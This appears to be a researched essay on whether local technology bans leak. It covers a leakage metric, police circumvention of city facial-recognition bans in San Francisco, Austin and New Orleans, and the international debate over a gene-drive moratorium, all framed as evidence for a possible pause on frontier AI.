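# Do local technology bans and moratoria hold? The record on enforcement and leakage, and what it suggests for a pause on frontier AI

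## What does it mean for a ban to hold or to leak?

A local technology ban forbids a technology in one city or country while people elsewhere remain free to use it. In 2019, San Francisco banned its departments from using face recognition, software that compares a photograph with a database of known faces. A week after a stabbing on June 10, 2021, a San Francisco police officer sent footage of the suspect to an investigator at a fusion center, an office where state and local agencies pool intelligence, and asked for a face search. Six days later, the officer made the same request to the police in neighbouring Daly City. Neither request produced a match, and a colleague recognised the suspect in early July after three ordinary alerts, according to the San Francisco Police Department's (2023) account to the city's Board of Supervisors.

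It is hard to say whether the ban held. It made the officer go outside the department but did not keep the officer from asking. Mixed results like this are common, and comparing them requires fixed terms and a way of counting.

### Terms

A ban is a rule that forbids an activity indefinitely. A moratorium is a halt meant to last until a set date or until a condition is met, and it may be law or only an agreed norm. A de facto moratorium is a halt that no binding rule requires. For example, according to Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

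A ban is enforceable if someone with the power and the will to act can detect breaches, prove them and penalise them. A ban can meet some of these conditions and not others. In San Francisco, detection and proof worked, if slowly, because the police department has to report on its surveillance technology every year, which is how the public learned of the requests. But MacMillan (2024) reported in the Washington Post that the department faced no consequences from the city, even though its own spokesman said the requests broke the city's ordinance.

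A substitute is a product or method that serves much the same purpose as the restricted one but falls outside the rule. A chokepoint is an input that the activity requires and few suppliers control. Nuclear weapons have a chokepoint because, as Nick Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to produce. He then imagines a world in which a bomb could be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments there could not prevent bomb-making by controlling supplies unless they confiscated the glass and batteries.

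### Counting what leaks

Leakage is activity that continues by moving to another place, another actor or a substitute because of the restriction. The usual measure comes from climate policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, defines carbon leakage in the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. The same ratio works for any activity that one can count:

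L = rise outside / fall inside

net reduction = (1 − L) × fall inside

If L is 0, the whole local fall is a gain. If L is 1, the activity has only moved. L can also exceed 1, and it is negative when a restriction in one place discourages the activity elsewhere.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city's police run 1,000 face searches a year and the surrounding agencies run 3,000. The city passes a ban. Over the next year, its records show 200 searches, and the surrounding agencies run 3,240. Searches fall by 800 inside the city and rise by 240 outside it, so leakage, L, is 240 / 800 = 0.30, and the net reduction is 0.70 × 800 = 560 searches. This matches the fall in the regional total from 4,000 to 3,440. The 200 searches still run inside the city are non-compliance, which the calculation already reflects by using a fall of 800 rather than 1,000.

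The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to measure. If officers in the city ran another 100 searches without recording them, the true fall was 700, not 800. If the agencies outside would have run 100 more searches anyway, because the software was getting cheaper, then the ban accounts for only 140 of the 240 extra searches there.

| Invented case | Fall inside | Rise outside because of the ban | L | Net reduction |
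|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the records at face value | 800 | 240 | 0.30 | 560 |
| 100 searches in the city went unrecorded | 700 | 240 | 0.34 | 460 |
| Outside searches would have grown by 100 anyway | 800 | 140 | 0.18 | 660 |

So the same records fit a net reduction of 460 or of 660, depending on facts that nobody in the city may know.

L also counts only activity, which may do more harm in some places than in others. In *Time to fix the biodiversity leak* (2025), Andrew Balmford and colleagues warn that when conservation pushes farming or logging into places richer in species, the harm there may exceed the local benefit. The Jamaica Observer's *Conservation efforts can shift nature loss to more vulnerable regions* (2025) reports an example from Balmford: after China banned logging, its timber imports from southeast Asia, where the biodiversity value is much higher, rose sharply. If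 each unit of activity does w times as much harm outside as inside, the net gain becomes (1 − wL) × fall inside. At an L of 0.30, a ban then does more harm than good once w exceeds about 3.3.

### Routes

The most obvious way for a ban to leak is through another jurisdiction, where the restricted activity can grow even if nobody moves there. The IPCC describes one channel in which climate policy raises fuel prices at home and production shifts to laxer regions, and another in which lower demand in the countries that act reduces the world price of fossil fuel, so people elsewhere burn more of it. A restriction can also leak through an intermediary who is not bound by the rule and does the restricted activity for someone who is. The San Francisco officer was looking for such an intermediary. Users may also switch to a substitute that the rule's drafters left out or did not foresee.

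In concealment, the activity stays where it was but drops out of the records. Strictly speaking, this is noncompliance rather than leakage, but it distorts the estimate of L, as the invented example shows, and it often accompanies the other routes.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* distinguishes shifts in the place, time, target, offence and tactic of crime. Technology policymakers tend to overlook shifts in time, in which people do the forbidden thing before a rule takes effect or after it lapses.

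A 2008 review of crime prevention projects by Guerette and Bowers, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also summarises, counts against the assumption that activity stopped in one place must reappear in another. It found displacement in 26 percent of the instances where evaluators had looked for it, and benefits that spread beyond the project in 27 percent. For movement between places, the figures were 23 percent for displacement and 37 percent for spreading benefits. These are shares of cases in which some effect appeared, so they give no value for L, and a company with offices abroad has more options than a burglar. L can also vary for the same activity. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a review that pools earlier studies, found that forecasts of leakage are lower when a scheme covers more of the world's emissions.

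### Success as delay

L can be low in the first year and reach 1 by the tenth. A restriction that eventually leaks completely may still have been worth having, because when a technology arrives matters. Bostrom argues that even if every possible technology will be developed sooner or later, the order of arrival can make an important difference, and it is better for a protective technology to come before the destructive one it guards against.

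The history of the atomic bomb shows how one might measure such a delay. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the war ended, helped by spies in the American programme. On the estimate that Bostrom cites, the Soviet effort would have succeeded without them within another year or two. American secrecy could therefore delay a Soviet bomb but not prevent it, and the leak shortened that delay by at most a year or two.

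The value of a delay depends on what people do with it, and the delay can shrink as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of a possible two-country pause on advanced AI, points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause even if both sides comply. A country that starts cheating later therefore needs less time to get back to the point where everyone stopped.

### Harms that add up and harms that need one breach

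Whether an L of 0.30 is good news depends on the harm. Some harms grow with volume. If every face search carries about the same small risk of a wrongful arrest, a ban that prevents 560 searches removes 560 times that risk, and a partial ban helps in proportion to its net reduction in searches. Bostrom calls an extreme version of this a "Type-2b vulnerability", in which a great many actors each do slight damage and the sum is catastrophic. His example is a climate much more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one.

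A single breach anywhere is enough to cause a threshold harm. Bostrom's "Type-1 vulnerability" is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction can cause it. His clearest example is an imagined biological agent that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions after a single release. His imagined world of easy nuclear bombs is an intermediate case, because one person destroys one city and it takes hundreds of such people to ruin a civilisation.

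Partial measures reduce risk only a little near the threshold end. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with such motives might cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take one such person, a hundred or a hundred thousand, so he spreads probability fairly evenly across the orders of magnitude. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the possibilities span three to six orders, that is 5 to 10 percent of the range, which is roughly the chance that the halving prevents a catastrophe.

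In a second invented example, twenty laboratories each have an independent 5 percent chance per year of causing the disaster. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If fifteen obey a ban perfectly and five ignore it, the chance falls to 23 percent. Over ten years, though, those five still have a 92 percent chance of causing the disaster. The average wait for the disaster grows from about 1.6 years to about 4.4, so a leaky ban mostly delays a threshold harm.

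Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, drew a related distinction between goods whose total is the sum of what everyone contributes and goods for which only the smallest contribution counts. His example of the second kind was a low-lying island where each resident builds a stretch of dyke and the sea comes in over the lowest one. The example suits threshold harms well, but Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, found that it overlooks an option. A nervous resident can build a dyke round all of his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour. On Brooks's square island with two residents, the nervous one then builds three lengths of dyke instead of two, and the total is five where a joint effort would need four. The extra length is wasteful, but it keeps his land dry. Similarly, one careless actor abroad is decisive only where people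 at home have no protection of their own, such as a vaccine, or cannot put it in place in time.

### Compared with what?

Perfect compliance may mean very little. Some scholars had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) is a reply to them, and includes a story about a school board member who finds that the orchestras in her district, after a 75 percent cut in rehearsals, make no more mistakes than those in a rival district. She decides that rehearsals are useless, without considering that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States choose their treaties too, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

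On this view, the important feature of an agreement is its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues model two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. A good record on shallow agreements is therefore poor evidence that a deep one would survive.

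The same problem arises with technology bans. If nobody was ready to use the banned technology, the ban causes no fall in use inside its jurisdiction, even if everyone obeys, and L is zero divided by zero. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating the counterfactual from conditions at signing or from the earlier trend, and admit that both methods are crude. For a technology that nobody has used yet, both give zero. The alternative is to look for actors who had the means and a motive to use the technology but held back. The research group AI Impacts collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which covers technologies that someone could expect to gain substantial value from but gave up because of the harm to others. The group has investigated only three of the cases on its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries,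 and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The list also includes many cases that the group considers plausible but has not examined, such as human genetic engineering.

People can also undercount restraint. Maas argues that they remember the weapons that states built, forget the ones they dropped, and tend to assume that any abandoned technology they do recall was never viable. He counts some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. He also grants that in some of his cases the people in charge stopped simply because they thought the technology would not work or would cost too much. An accurate count of restraint would exclude those cases and include the forgotten ones, but nobody has a full list of either.

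### The cases

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Most of the evidence on whether a pause on frontier AI could hold comes from restrictions on other things: city bans on police face recognition; moratoria on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population; government rules and scientific norms against gene-edited babies; and export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and on AI chips now. Economists have also measured relocation well in a few industries, and their work provides numbers that the technology cases mostly lack. The useful facts about each case are whom the restriction bound, how breaches came to light, how much activity stopped, and where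 the rest went.

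## Did city bans on facial recognition stop the police from using it?

To run a face search, an officer needs a probe image, such as a still from a surveillance camera. Software compares the face with a database that may hold millions of photographs and returns the most similar ones. A person then picks one candidate, sometimes out of dozens, or none. MacMillan notes that the result can depend on the quality of the image and the biases of the person choosing. Police say they treat a match as a lead, not proof, so they rarely mention it in their reports and do not present it in court. Live facial recognition continuously compares the faces of people passing cameras with a watch list and sends an alert when it finds a match.

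A police force can benefit from a facial recognition search without owning a facial recognition system. When San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, Fortune (2019) cited a Georgetown Law estimate that police could already search the faces of half of all Americans, mostly in an FBI system with about 411 million photographs. The ban did not shut down that system or stop any other agency from using it.

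### What the ordinances forbid

San Francisco passed the first ban, and at least sixteen more municipalities followed within three years, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that campaigns for such laws. The laws bind a city's own departments, including the police. Many copy Boston's definition of the technology, which covers any automated or partly automated process that helps identify people, or gather information about them, from their facial features. That includes software that guesses a person's mood as well as software that identifies them.

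Even a broad definition of facial recognition leaves police with substitutes. The Marshall Project (2025) describes a police tracking system that falls outside most of these laws because it does not use biometric data. The system can follow people even when a mask or a bad camera angle hides their faces. Oakland's ordinance comes closer to covering such tools because it includes software that records characteristics of the head or body to infer where a person is. New Orleans went further in 2020 and banned software that tracks people by their characteristics, according to EPIC (2022), a privacy organisation.

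A ban's wording matters most when one agency runs searches for another. Many local police forces have no facial recognition system of their own and send photographs to a state agency, a fusion center or the FBI. A ban on using the software may change little if officers can still use the results, and the ordinances differ widely in how they treat those results.

| City | Rule on results that come from outside |
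|---|---|
| Berkeley | City staff may not request, obtain or use them. They must log any that arrive by accident and report them every year. |
| Austin | City staff may not use "information obtained" from the technology, unless the city manager approves it for an imminent threat. |
| Boston | Police may not ask another agency to search, but may have access to results through other agencies. |
| Easthampton, Massachusetts | Police may use results from other police agencies but not from businesses, according to the department. |
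| Northampton, Massachusetts | Police may use results from both, according to the police chief. An ACLU lawyer disagrees. |
| Pittsburgh | The ban does not cover databases and technology that other government bodies run. |

The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* examined 17 bans in early 2021 and found six cities where officials acknowledged openings of this kind. When Pittsburgh's council passed its ban, one member, Ricky Burgess, voted for it under protest. He called it window dressing because the city was already getting face searches through the state of Pennsylvania. A police spokesperson told MacMillan that the department does not use facial recognition, which is consistent with Burgess's account if the state runs the searches.

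The Northampton dispute is over a law with no written exception. Chad Marlow of the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, argued that the ordinance forbids the city to spend any resources on facial recognition, even staff time, and so rules out using anyone else's results. Unless somebody takes the question to court, officers will presumably follow the police chief's reading.

In September 2020, Portland, Oregon, banned facial recognition by the police and by private businesses in restaurants and other places open to the public. Amazon lobbied the city for the first time, spending $12,000, and the local business alliance asked for exemptions for businesses including airlines, banks, hotels and shops. The final law exempts anyone, such as the border agency at the airport, who needs the technology to comply with federal, state or local law.

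Baltimore did nearly the reverse, with a moratorium that barred residents, businesses and most of the city government from using the technology until December 2022 but exempted the city police (Lazzarotti, Gavejian and Atrakchi, 2021, *Baltimore Officially Bans Private Use of Facial Recognition Technology*). The council had to exempt the police because the state of Maryland controlled the department. A violation could bring twelve months in jail, according to the trade publication Security Informed.

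### Outside requests in San Francisco and Austin

San Francisco's ban was first publicly tested in September 2020, when the San Francisco Chronicle reported that police had charged a man with illegally firing a gun after a face search had named him. The police said they had not asked for a search. They had sent other agencies a bulletin with the suspect's photograph, and the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, the region's fusion center, had run the photograph through its software and replied with a name. The department said several officers had already recognised the man. Mike Sena, the center's director, told The Markup that the ban does not apply to the center, which runs a face search whenever it gets an identification request. A police spokesman told The Markup that the department would no longer be able to use any identification that came from facial recognition.

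The department disclosed five requests to the Board of Supervisors, including the two about the June 2021 stabbing. According to MacMillan, two officers made all five in 2020 and 2021 to identify suspects in robbery, assault and stabbing cases, and none produced a match.

Austin had a stricter rule and more known breaches. Between May 2022 and January 2024, police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles to the north, sent Austin officers the results of at least 13 face searches. Austin officers had asked by email in at least six cases, and it is unclear whether anyone had asked in at least seven others. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin officers recommended him to each other. In December 2022, for example, a detective wrote to him on the recommendation of the robbery unit.

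Leander had a contract with Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of images collected from social media and other websites. Clearview forbids customers from sharing their access, and in 2023 its chief executive announced limits on exporting results. The Leander officer at least sometimes got around those limits by pasting pictures into emails.

After one of these searches, an Austin officer wrote back "That's him!", and the man in the pictures was later charged with aggravated assault. Another search identified a suspect in the armed robbery of a shop, who says he is innocent. Both men were awaiting trial when MacMillan's article appeared in May 2024. The Austin police said that neither the department nor the city had authorised the searches, and they opened a review. According to a council statement reported in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition*, the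 city had not been aware of the complaint.

### What the numbers can show

The five requests in San Francisco and the 13 results in Austin are minimums. The San Francisco figure is the police department's own account of its breaches. The Austin figure comes from public records and documents from confidential sources, and it covers only one neighbouring department. Both figures would probably miss a request that an officer made by phoning a friend in another force.

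Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told MacMillan that the police commonly used a quieter method, sending out "be on the lookout" flyers and leaving other agencies to run the faces through facial recognition. The department's spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". In the 2020 gun case, another agency did run a face from a police flyer, but that does not show that the police planned it. Sena's center searches every identification request it receives, so a result could come back whether or not the officers wanted one.

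A worse problem is that neither city's disclosures include the number of searches officers ran or requested before the ban, so they can't be used to work out how far that number fell. The best comparison is New Orleans, which lifted its own ban in 2022 and then made the police report their searches. Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023) reports that police made 15 requests and completed 13 searches between October 2022 and July 2023, or about 17 searches a year. Austin's 13 known results in about 20 months come to about 8 a year, nearly half the rate of lawful searches in New Orleans, despite Austin's ban.

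The comparison is rough, because Austin is much larger and New Orleans still had tight limits. New Orleans officers could search only for violent crime suspects or missing persons, and they had to send every photograph through a state office. A city with no restrictions would probably search more, but the New Orleans count shows that a small number of recorded searches is not in itself evidence that a ban worked.

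### New Orleans

The New Orleans city council banned facial recognition and three other kinds of surveillance technology in December 2020, after the police had concealed their use of facial recognition. City officials had denied for years that the police used it, until The Lens, a local news outlet, reported in November 2020 that they did, apparently without the police superintendent's knowledge. The ACLU of Louisiana also obtained emails that confirmed the practice.

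Violent crime then rose while the police force shrank to its smallest size in decades. The NOLA Coalition, an alliance of more than a hundred businesses and local groups, made repealing the ban one of its first goals. Jason Williams, who had helped write the ban as a council member and was now district attorney, told the council that the technology could be a "force multiplier". In July 2022, the council voted 4 to 2 to lift the ban, and in August it unanimously added safeguards.

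Under the new rules, detectives had to send a still image to a state fusion center in Baton Rouge, which would report a match only if at least two trained examiners agreed. The ordinance forbade live alerts and arrests based on a match alone, and required quarterly reports to the council, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*. The first search, in October 2022, failed because the photograph was poor, according to the criminal justice association NCJA's summary of a Politico analysis. Of the 13 searches in the first nine months, five produced a match. Two were bad matches, and in a third case the police arrested someone else because the man the software had picked was not in the area at the time. The other two cases were still open in July 2023, and no search had led to an arrest.

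Detectives complained that this process was slow and often found nothing, according to a federally mandated audit of the department in 2023. From early 2023, they had a faster alternative in Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded in 2009 by Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer. It has access to about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, churches and other private buildings. After a local woman left it $87,000, it bought cameras that can recognise a face from about 700 feet away. About 200 cameras can now do this, mostly in the French Quarter and the business districts nearby.

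Lagarde compiled a database of more than 30,000 people, partly from police mug shots, and decided whom the cameras should watch for. When the software found a match, it sent the person's name and location to an app on officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed the arrangement after it had run for two years.

In one 2024 case, a detective looking for someone who had snatched a phone sent Lagarde stills from city cameras. Lagarde used software that recognises clothing to find earlier footage of the suspect, then ran a face search on clearer images from it. The search suggested a name, which the detective checked against photographs on social media before getting an arrest warrant. Lagarde then put the man on the watch list. A few days later, a camera in the French Quarter recognised him, and the police arrested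 him. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help in identifying him, but not the face search or the live alert.

Project NOLA claimed that its facial recognition cameras had contributed to at least 34 arrests by May 2025. The lawful route had contributed to one. Officers left all the Project NOLA cases out of their reports to the council, and at least four of the people they arrested faced only nonviolent charges, for which the ordinance did not allow facial recognition. The figure of 34 comes from the group's Facebook posts and could be too high or too low. Lagarde said that he posts only a small fraction of his matches, while a police sergeant said that Lagarde sometimes overstates the technology's role.

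Williams and some other officials argued that this did not break the ordinance, because the police neither owned the cameras nor had a contract with Lagarde. On that view, an alert is like a call from a neighbour who sees a crime from the window. The analogy fails in the phone case, where the detective asked for the help. It also leaves out the watch list, which subjects ordinary people walking down Bourbon Street to a police search. A rule like Portland's might have covered the bars and hotels that host the cameras, but the New Orleans ordinance regulated only what the police did.

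In April 2025, the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, told Project NOLA to turn off the automated alerts until she was sure they were lawful. The Post had been asking for records about the alerts since February. The halt began in the district that includes the French Quarter and became citywide a few weeks later, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*.

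But Kirkpatrick wanted the alerts back. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reports that she asked the council for them in June, citing the New Year's Day attack on Bourbon Street and the escape of ten inmates from the city jail in May. Two council members had drafted an ordinance that would have permitted live recognition in searches for missing persons and for 49 listed crimes, from murder to purse snatching, and barred the use of the data for immigration enforcement. But since August 1, a Louisiana law, Act 399, has made it a felony for local officials to refuse formal requests from federal immigration agencies. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) reports that at least one council member decided to vote no because he doubted that the ordinance's protections could withstand the state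 law. After several postponements, a sponsor withdrew the ordinance in August 2025, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

The pause covered only the automated alerts to city police, so it might have made no difference to a wanted person in the French Quarter. Lagarde told French that the US Marshals Service, the federal drug and firearms agencies and the state police troop that patrols New Orleans still received the alerts. In December 2025, Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*, an NPR story, reported that Project NOLA also sent city police "unsolicited" tips when its cameras spotted someone the department was looking for.

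*New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, ACLU, 2026) describes emails in which officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects in November 2025. In one email, Lagarde told a detective that he had reactivated her account. Matthew Wollenweber, the privacy researcher who obtained the emails, found no order telling officers to stop. He had received no records from after November, so Stanley's view that the practice continued into 2026 is an inference, though a reasonable one.

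The 2022 ordinance remained in place in April 2026, and Project NOLA's website was still advertising automatic alerts that summer, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that on August 31 the city announced it would not apply to a $300 million federal programme that pays for high-tech policing in return for help with deportations. The mayor, Helena Moreno, had opposed lifting the ban as a council member in 2022. The decision kept federal money for new surveillance out of the city's budget but did not affect Project NOLA's private network, which the city does not pay for.

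### Who caught the breaches, and what followed

The EFF considers lawsuits by residents the best way to enforce a ban. Oakland lets any person sue over any violation. If only people whom the police had searched could sue, the right would be weak, because most of them would never find out. A judge can order Oakland to comply and award damages to people whose faces it searched. San Francisco lets plaintiffs who win recover their legal fees. Other cities enforce their bans in different ways. Minneapolis keeps evidence from illegal searches out of court, Berkeley protects whistle-blowers, and Brookline, Massachusetts, disciplines employees who break the rules.

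The known consequences for police have been slight. San Francisco's internal investigators examined all five requests, but the department would not say whether it had disciplined anyone. Boudin said he was wary of prosecuting cases that might rest on illegal searches, but that deters police only while the district attorney takes that view. In New Orleans, Wollenweber filed a complaint against the officers whose emails he had found. The police department dismissed it, saying that asking Project NOLA for a search was not a "use" of facial recognition. The reports on all three cities describe internal reviews and complaints, but no court ruling against a city.

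Cities also learned of police use late, and mostly from outsiders. Journalists exposed the hidden use in New Orleans in 2020, the San Francisco gun case, the Leander searches and the Project NOLA alerts. Wollenweber's records requests showed that officers still went to Project NOLA after the pause. The main exception is San Francisco's annual surveillance report, in which the police listed their own breaches. Even there, the breaches became national news after a watchdog group, Secure Justice, passed the report to MacMillan. In New Orleans, a police captain flagged the alerts during an internal review, but by then they had run for about two years.

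The New Orleans council also had an audit, but it missed the Project NOLA cases because the consultants counted only the searches that police had submitted, and officers had not submitted those. Defence lawyers might have noticed, but they had little information, because prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about a face search. The city's chief public defender pointed out that Project NOLA, as a private body, does not have to share its match data either.

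### Repeals and the current count

New Orleans was one of several places to loosen its rules. Virginia barred its local police from using facial recognition in 2021 and replaced the ban the following year with guidelines that permit broad use, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States*. The governor of Massachusetts signed a statewide restriction only after pressing for exceptions. San Francisco voters approved Proposition E in 2024. Kennedy (2024), in *Police circumvent FRT bans by asking neighbors for help*, says it lets the police use face-scanning cameras without prior approval from the Board of Supervisors. MacMillan, writing the same month, still listed San Francisco among the cities that ban the technology, so it is uncertain how much of the 2019 ban the vote removed.

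Published counts of the bans measure different things. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, counted 21 cities or counties, plus Vermont, that had voted by May 2024 to prohibit police use. A year later, it counted four states, and at least 19 cities in other states, that explicitly barred their police from live recognition. Its *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), updated in December 2025, lists 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions with laws on facial recognition of any kind, including laws that only regulate it. There are therefore probably about 20 local bans in force and, if the guide is complete, no more than 23. That is only slightly more than the 17 the EFF counted in 2022.

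### Did the bans fail, or did they cut use to a trickle?

The evidence that the bans failed is that police breached them in three large cities and no one is known to have been penalized. But those are only three of about twenty cities with bans, and reporters are more likely to write about a city where they have found a breach. If San Francisco's ban had changed nothing, many detectives would probably have sent photographs out and kept doing so. The department's list contains only two officers and no request after 2021, so either other officers hid their requests or most obeyed the ban. In Austin, detectives learned by word of mouth that a man in Leander could help them, which suggests that they had no easy way to run a search at work.

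The opposite claim, that the bans cut face searches to very few, needs a count from before the bans, and the disclosures from San Francisco and Austin do not include one. Without it, nobody can calculate a leakage rate for either city. Official numbers can also be unreliable. In New Orleans, police reports to the council showed one or two searches a month and almost no arrests, but left out dozens of arrests that live alerts had contributed to.

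The bans in San Francisco and Austin seem slightly more likely to have reduced police use of facial recognition than to have failed. In the known breaches, neither department used a face search system of its own. Officers who wanted a search had to find a willing colleague elsewhere, and in San Francisco this produced nothing. The New Orleans rules failed, at least until April 2025. By Project NOLA's count, the forbidden live alerts contributed to about 34 times as many arrests as the permitted searches did.

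The searches that continue may also be riskier than the ones a ban prevents. In New Orleans, the lawful route required two trained examiners to agree, whereas officers on the street got a name and a location on a phone. Clearview's chief executive warned customers that sharing results with untrained people could lead to more mistakes, and the Austin detectives received their results as pictures in an email. By May 2025, journalists had documented at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that involved facial recognition. If the remaining searches skip checks like those in New Orleans, a ban that stops most searches will reduce harm by a smaller share than it reduces searches.

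## Did a moratorium keep gene drives out of the wild?

A gene drive is a piece of DNA that passes to far more than half of an animal's offspring. Most animals carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and pass on one of the two at random. A new gene on only one copy therefore reaches about half of the offspring and, unless it helps its carriers, stays about as rare as it was.

Researchers build most gene drives with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. They insert the genes for CRISPR into one chromosome, sometimes with another gene they want to spread. In the cells that produce eggs or sperm, CRISPR cuts the matching place on the partner chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive from the intact chromosome. Both chromosomes then carry the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and the process repeats in each of them.

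The effect is easy to calculate for an idealised population that mates at random. Let q be the share of chromosomes that carry the gene, and t the share of offspring that inherit it from a parent with one copy. In the next generation, the share is

q′ = q² + 2tq(1 − q)

For an ordinary gene, t is 0.5 and q does not change. For a perfect drive, t is 1, and the share of chromosomes without the drive is squared in every generation. If the release makes up 1 percent of the population at the start, the drive spreads like this:

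| Generation | Ordinary gene | Perfect drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 15% |
| 6 | 1% | 47% |
| 8 | 1% | 92% |

Malaria mosquitoes can go through ten or more generations in a year, but real drives spread less neatly than that pace suggests. Wild mosquitoes live in scattered populations, and a cell sometimes repairs the cut badly, leaving a mutation that stops the drive from cutting there again. Still, the P element, a natural piece of self-copying DNA, spread through wild fruit flies across most of the world within a few decades in the twentieth century.

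Researchers mainly want to use gene drives against malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. A drive could make mosquitoes unable to carry the parasite or reduce their numbers. In 2018, a team at Imperial College London tested a drive meant to reduce numbers in caged malaria mosquitoes. It disrupts a gene that females need to develop normally, so females with two disrupted copies are sterile. The drive reached every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations, and the caged populations died out.

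One country that releases a gene drive could therefore make the decision for its neighbours too. This makes gene drives close to a threshold harm, which a single breach is enough to cause, although the effects on neighbouring countries are uncertain and might be mostly beneficial.

### The moratorium that governments never adopted

Campaigners against gene drives took their case to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country has joined, though the United States has not. According to *Synthetic Biology and the CBD* (2016), a campaigners' brief from the International Civil Society Working Group on Synthetic Biology, the treaty's members had by then been discussing synthetic biology, a broad term for engineering living things, for six years, and no other international body was working on how to govern it.

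The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Cancún that December, and more than 160 groups asked them for a moratorium on releases. They did not agree to one. In their decision, *Synthetic biology*, they noted that a 2014 paragraph urging governments to be cautious and to approve field trials only after a proper risk assessment could also apply to some organisms with gene drives. At the same meeting, the parties blocked new guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives and closed down the expert group that could have written it, as Ricarda Steinbrecher of the Federation of German Scientists complained in a statement from the campaign organisation ETC Group (2016).

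The next meeting, in Egypt in November 2018, produced the text that still matters most, decision 14/19, also titled *Synthetic biology*. Under it, governments should consider releasing organisms with engineered gene drives, even as an experiment, only if three conditions are met. There must have been a sound risk assessment of that particular case, measures must be in place to avoid or limit harm, and, where appropriate, the organisers must have sought or obtained the consent of the indigenous peoples and local communities that the release might affect.

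Both sides claimed the decision as a win. African states had urged the parties to reject wording that resembled a moratorium, and the parties did so, according to Legal Planet's *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives* (2018). The groups that had wanted a moratorium also hailed the outcome, Saez reported from the meeting in *UN Biodiversity Convention Agrees On Precautionary Approach To Synthetic Biology* (2018). GMWatch (2018), which campaigns against genetic engineering, expected the decision to slow gene drives because the formal guidance on risk assessment would take years to write.

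The wording supports both readings. Like some moratoria, decision 14/19 sets conditions, but they apply to each release separately, and the government that wants the release decides whether it has met them. The decision therefore works more like a self-assessment than a halt. Nobody else has to agree that the risk assessment was sound, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets each government judge whether it needs consent at all. The parties also only "called upon" governments to meet these conditions, which is weaker than a legal duty, and a country outside the treaty has not accepted even that.

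Legal Planet also objected that a field test inside one country does not necessarily put its neighbours at risk, and that the parties' text on gene drives mentioned neither cross-border risk nor any article of the treaty. The objection is fair for a drive that would stay on a remote island. But for one that spreads as in the table above, cross-border risk is the best reason to have an international rule, and it is odd that the parties left it out.

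GMWatch was right that the guidance would take years. The parties adopted it in Cali in 2024, six years after the decision, and it is voluntary. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024) praised the guidance for weighing both risks and benefits, including fewer cases of mosquito-borne disease. Its adoption ended whatever delay the lack of guidance had caused. Wider oversight was also becoming less secure. An expert group had just assessed five new technologies, among them gene drives against disease-carrying insects and invasive species, and some parties in Cali wanted such assessments to stop, according to the Third World Network, which is critical of gene drives.

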